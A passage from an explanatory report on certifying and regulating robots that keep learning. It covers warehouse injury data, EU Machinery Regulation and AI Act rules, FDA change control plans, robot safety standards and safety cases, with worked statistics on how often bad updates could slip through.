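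The change may also reflect how injuries are classified. If robotic sites have more light work to offer, someone with a strained shoulder may stay at work instead of going home, and the same injury then counts as non-severe. In the example above, severe injuries fell by 2 and non-severe ones rose by 2.3, so this difference in classification could in principle account for most of the change. It wouldn't easily explain why non-severe injuries rose so much in busy periods, so it is probably not the only explanation.

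Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports Reveal's finding that from 2016 to 2019, Amazon's robotic warehouses had a serious-injury rate over 50% above that of its other warehouses. This could be consistent with the drop in severe injuries, because Reveal's "serious" injuries include those that lead to job restrictions, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon warehouses robots higher injury rates report reveal*. Reveal's figures therefore combine severe injuries with many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. The combined rate would be 50% higher if non-severe injuries made up about three quarters of the total at traditional sites. Reveal's comparison also didn't adjust for other differences between the warehouses, so some of the gap may not be due to robots.

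Amazon told Reveal that robotics made its jobs safer and more efficient. It later said that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable and lost-time incidents in 2022. The lower rate of lost-time incidents agrees with Burtch and colleagues' finding on severe injuries. The lower rate of recordable incidents is harder to reconcile with a 77% rise in non-severe injuries, though conditions may have changed by 2022. Amazon's figures are a simple comparison between sites, so they have the same weakness as Reveal's. Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure* (2023) reports that the company has since tested a new system, Sequoia, with a workstation that it says is more ergonomic.

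When a robot learns on the job, every update can change the pace of its coworkers' work. Suppose a new version lets an arm deliver 330 items an hour to a coworker instead of 300. Over eight hours, the coworker has to make 240 more reaches. The robot's success rate may have improved and its safety layer may work perfectly, so its own records would show no problem. Strain injuries also take time to develop. If the coworker develops a shoulder injury after three months of weekly updates, the injury follows about 13 versions, and the injury record can't show which of them made the work too fast.

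## What certification rules accept as evidence

Before a company can sell robots in Europe, it has to show that they meet safety rules, and those rules largely determine what evidence it collects. Legislators wrote most of these rules for machines that don't change after they leave the factory. For a robot that keeps learning, certification can cover one version of the robot, the maker's process for changing it, or the safety layer that limits the robot.

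### Who assesses a learning machine

The main rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Makers can assess most machines themselves by carrying out a risk assessment, writing the technical documentation and declaring that the machine meets the safety requirements in Annex III. For six categories, they must involve an outside assessor called a notified body. Four of these are mechanical equipment such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in to perform a safety function.

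When a safety system that learns is built into a robot, the outside assessment covers only that system. If a picking arm's policy learns every week but a fixed scanner and brakes protect people, the maker can assess the whole robot without an outside body. If the program that detects people also learns, a notified body has to assess that program.

The maker can choose between three kinds of outside assessment:

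- In an EU type-examination, the notified body studies the design documents and examines a specimen, so it approves a version. The certificate lasts at most five years, and any modification that may affect compliance needs additional approval.
- Under full quality assurance, it approves the maker's process for designing, testing and inspecting its machines. It audits the maker periodically and can visit unannounced.
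- In unit verification, it examines each machine separately.

If a maker updates a person detector that learns every week, it could need about 260 additional approvals over a five-year certificate. Quality assurance looks more practical, because the maker has to report changes in its quality system rather than changes in each product. But the notified body then relies mostly on the maker's own tests to catch a bad version.

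### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only models that keep changing after release, or it could cover any trained model, including one that stays fixed after release.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, supports the broad reading. It argues that the risk comes from a model's learned behaviour and remains even if the model never changes again. On this reading, a frozen neural network that detects people would need assessment by a notified body. Intertek sells assessments of this kind and cites no ruling or official guidance to support its view.

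The wording of the law fits the narrow reading better. Annex III requires makers to assess foreseeable hazards from "an intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and a frozen model does not evolve. The regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, also describe machines that can "learn to perform new actions".

Intertek has a better argument based on the purpose of the outside assessment. One reason to put a dangerous category on the strict list is that existing methods of assessing its risks are uncertain. They are also uncertain for a person detector that has stopped learning, since nobody can work out from its code how many people it will miss. The narrow reading still seems more likely to be right, but a maker who relies on it takes a legal risk.

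The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reported that the European Commission was preparing guidance on the regulation, with publication expected in 2026. Guidance could make assessors more consistent, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The answer matters more for a detector that a robot maker builds into its own product, as Agility may do with Digit 5, than for one sold separately. On the narrow reading, the robot maker could assess a frozen built-in detector itself. Detectors sold separately are on a second list, and their makers can assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has officially recognised) covering all the relevant requirements. If no such standard covers a learned detector, its maker needs a notified body whatever the answer.

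### What a robot may learn

Annex III has three specific duties for the control systems of self-evolving machines designed to work with some autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- Safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible "at all times to correct" the machine to keep it safe.

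A safety layer can keep a robot within its movement space, and engineers can support this with a proof. Limits on the task are harder to enforce, because measuring an arm's position doesn't show whether the arm is still packing phones. Annex III also doesn't specify how narrowly the maker has to define the task, and "packs phones" would exclude much more than "handles goods".

Another requirement prohibits the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules, including during learning, in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. A policy may still learn a better grip, but a safety layer that relaxes its own limits as it gathers data, like Fisac and colleagues' design, would need strong evidence that no relaxed limit could be dangerous.

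The required records would help with some investigations. Makers must enable a log of safety software versions that covers each version for five years after its upload. This log may not help the worker who develops a shoulder injury after 13 weekly updates, because the policy that sets the pace isn't necessarily safety software. A separate rule requires machines to collect evidence of any modification to their software, which should at least show when the policy changed. The version log and the decision data are also only for showing compliance to an authority that asks for them, and the regulation gives the injured worker no right to see them.

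The rules allow for the limits of human attention. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine can only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must perform its safety functions itself whatever the supervisor orders. Makers must also reduce strain on operators, taking into account the need to avoid work rates set by the machine and "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

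Self-evolving machines should also communicate their planned actions to operators, where relevant. But "operator" means someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so a coworker at the next bench may not count. Annex III separately requires makers to consider contact and psychological stress wherever people share a space with machinery. It doesn't require them to measure how soon a coworker can tell where a robot's arm is going, or how many failures a supervisor notices.

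### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change after release is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again.

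Suppose a warehouse retrains an arm to carry half-metre rods, a task the maker hadn't planned for. If the warehouse then has to add a second scanner and modify the safety controller to use it, the change is substantial. If the retrained arm only drops more boxes, the change may increase the risk without meeting the last condition.

A planned update is never a substantial modification, however much it changes the policy. The maker has to consider it in the original risk assessment. According to the recitals, that assessment should cover software updates that the maker foresees when the machine goes on sale. For most robots, the maker therefore approves its own planned updates in advance, but it must still correct or recall machines that turn out not to comply.

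Developers can foresee an update much more easily than its effects. The developers of the 96-robot fleet knew that retraining would change their policies, but a risk assessment written beforehand might not have included the retraining round that left a policy almost unable to assemble stools. The regulation has no general test that each planned version must pass.

It also sets no minimum number of trials. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the technical documentation has to describe, "where appropriate", the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the maker tested and validated it. A description of either 20 trials or 3 million could fit that wording, so whoever assesses the machine has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

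### What changed under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest product requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. These originally included AI safety components in some machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, usually called the Digital Omnibus, changed how the Act treats machinery.

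Commentators describe the change differently. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists machinery among the products whose compliance date moved to 2 August 2028. The French organisation EUROGIP reports that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery.

The legal text supports EUROGIP. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under the new Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. These include the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, but not the requirements for high-risk systems.

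Article 3 of the Omnibus, reprinted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the Commission to add replacement rules for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

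The legislators justify this in the Omnibus by saying that applying both laws might create overlaps and that the machinery sector needed simpler rules. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Omnibus lists several, such as letting companies build AI checks into their existing quality systems, so the legislators' argument isn't fully convincing.

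The ETUC also fears that the Commission will weaken the protections when it transfers them, and that workers will have no equivalent protection until 2028. The second point is a weaker criticism of the move, because the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply until 2 August 2028 even to products that stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation will also have some rules for learning machines from January 2027, though they don't cover matters such as bias in training data.

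Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to competent, trained people, and to tell workers before using one in the workplace. These duties no longer cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine. The Commission does not have to restore them in the replacement rules, because Article 26 is not on the list of provisions it must carry over. Other workplace safety law still applies to employers.

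The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects which systems must meet the new requirements due in 2028. As Social Europe notes, an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. If a frozen person detector built into a robot doesn't need one, it probably isn't high-risk. The requirements might then not apply to it, even though they are meant to prevent failures such as missing a person.

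### Oversight, feedback loops and planned changes

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Because human attention is limited, awareness may not prevent this bias. The article requires suitable design measures, but not an experiment showing that overseers catch failures.

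Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions. For a person detector, this could give buyers a detection rate they can't currently see. The article also requires makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The phone-packing robot that learned to prefer the rough method had this kind of problem.

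Article 43(4) lets a system keep learning without a new assessment if the maker determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. That assessment therefore approves a range of changes as well as the first version.

These articles take practical effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including some AI for managing workers. A system that assigns warehouse tasks to people according to their behaviour could be one of these. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. For AI in machinery, Articles 14 and 15 will apply only through the new requirements in Annex III. Article 43(4) isn't among the provisions to be carried over, but the Machinery Regulation treats planned changes similarly.

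### Approving a range of updates in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way to approve changes in advance. It regulates medical devices, so its rules cover a surgical robot but not a warehouse arm. Since 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Its guidance for software that uses AI, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

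1. A description of the modifications that the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing each version against criteria fixed beforehand, and releasing it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other.

The maker can then release updates without a new submission to the FDA, as long as the updates stay within the plan. If an update fails the agreed tests, the plan doesn't authorise its release.

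A similar plan for a picking arm might allow monthly retraining on new packages but not a new gripper or a higher speed. Before each update is released, the plan could require 299 consecutive trials without a dropped package and no decline in any existing skill beyond a stated limit. These requirements would be much easier to check than the maker's general statement that it expects the software to improve.

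| Rule | Who accepts planned changes | What the maker provides beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, most robots | The maker | A risk assessment that covers foreseeable hazards |
| Machinery Regulation, learning safety systems | A notified body | Design documents and a specimen, or a quality system |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Whoever carries out the first assessment | A description of the changes and of how the system will keep complying |
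| FDA change plan | The FDA | The changes, the tests with their pass marks, and the risks |

Even a good plan can let bad versions through if the maker uses it often. Suppose one candidate version in ten is unacceptable and the tests catch 95% of those. Each update then has a 0.5% chance of being a bad version that passes. With weekly updates, the chance that at least one such version reaches the robots within a year is

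1 − 0.995^52 = 23%

A regulator that approves a process should ask how many bad versions would pass the tests over the life of the plan, and how quickly the maker could detect and remove one.

### Standards for arms and humanoids

The US doesn't require government approval before a company sells a factory robot. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from serious recognised hazards, but the federal workplace regulator has no standard specifically for robots. Companies therefore rely heavily on voluntary standards.

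The main standard is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, including the tool and the object it carries. This edition also incorporates the earlier specification on shared workspaces, including its formula for separation distance. Typical evidence includes stopping times and distances, measured contact forces, and reliability ratings for safety functions. The standard therefore mainly covers the safety layer, so much of this evidence can remain valid when the policy changes.

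Eide and Holt criticise ISO's robot standards for covering what robots do physically but not whether they can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise when they shouldn't act. This is a real gap, because limits on force and speed don't prevent such mistakes.

ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that have to balance, is still a draft, with publication expected by mid-2028. Until then, a company that sells a humanoid in the EU has to meet Annex III without a standard specific to falling. Two of Annex III's requirements are difficult for a robot that needs power to stand: the machine must be stable enough to avoid falling during any action, and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation.

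Under the Machinery Regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective unreachable, the maker must come as close to it as possible. A maker could argue that barriers, or a robot that sits down when people approach, come close enough. But two makers could test the sitting response in different ways, because no published standard yet sets a common test for how far away people must be when a humanoid starts to sit. Once published, the new standard would create a legal presumption of compliance in the EU only if the Commission recognised it as a harmonised standard.

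### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument should cover. UL wrote it mainly for driverless vehicles, but the method also suits a robot arm.

The main claim might be that the arm won't hit a coworker. It depends on smaller claims, for instance that the arm never exceeds 1 metre per second, that the brakes stop it within 0.3 seconds and that the detector misses fewer than one approach in 1,000. Engineers can support the speed claim with a proof about the speed limiter, the braking claim with brake tests and the detection claim with trials. After an update, they need new evidence only for the claims that the update could affect.

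UL 4600 also calls for makers to monitor whether their claims stay true in use. Suppose a maker claims that its detector misses one in 1,000 approaches, and the detector then misses five of the next 1,000. If the claim were true, five or more misses would occur only about one time in 270, so the claim is probably false even if nobody has been hurt.

Under UL 4600, an independent assessor checks whether the maker's safety argument is complete and supported by the evidence. The standard doesn't set a general limit on how dangerous a machine may be. The assessor may still miss a hazard that the maker overlooked, as Uber overlooked pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The standard includes long lists of hazards to make such omissions less likely. Approval applies to the argument for a particular product, and the maker has to revise that argument as the product changes.

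Eide and Holt go further and propose that each permission cover one robot doing one kind of task at one site, and lapse if the robot's record gets worse. To work fairly independently around people in places such as hospitals, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. They acknowledge that nobody has validated these numbers.

The required hours are too few to support the claim. Even after 400 hours without an intervention, the true rate could plausibly be 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the proposed limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. At 40 hours a week, that would take 30 weeks, and a robot updated weekly would have run about 30 different policies in that time.
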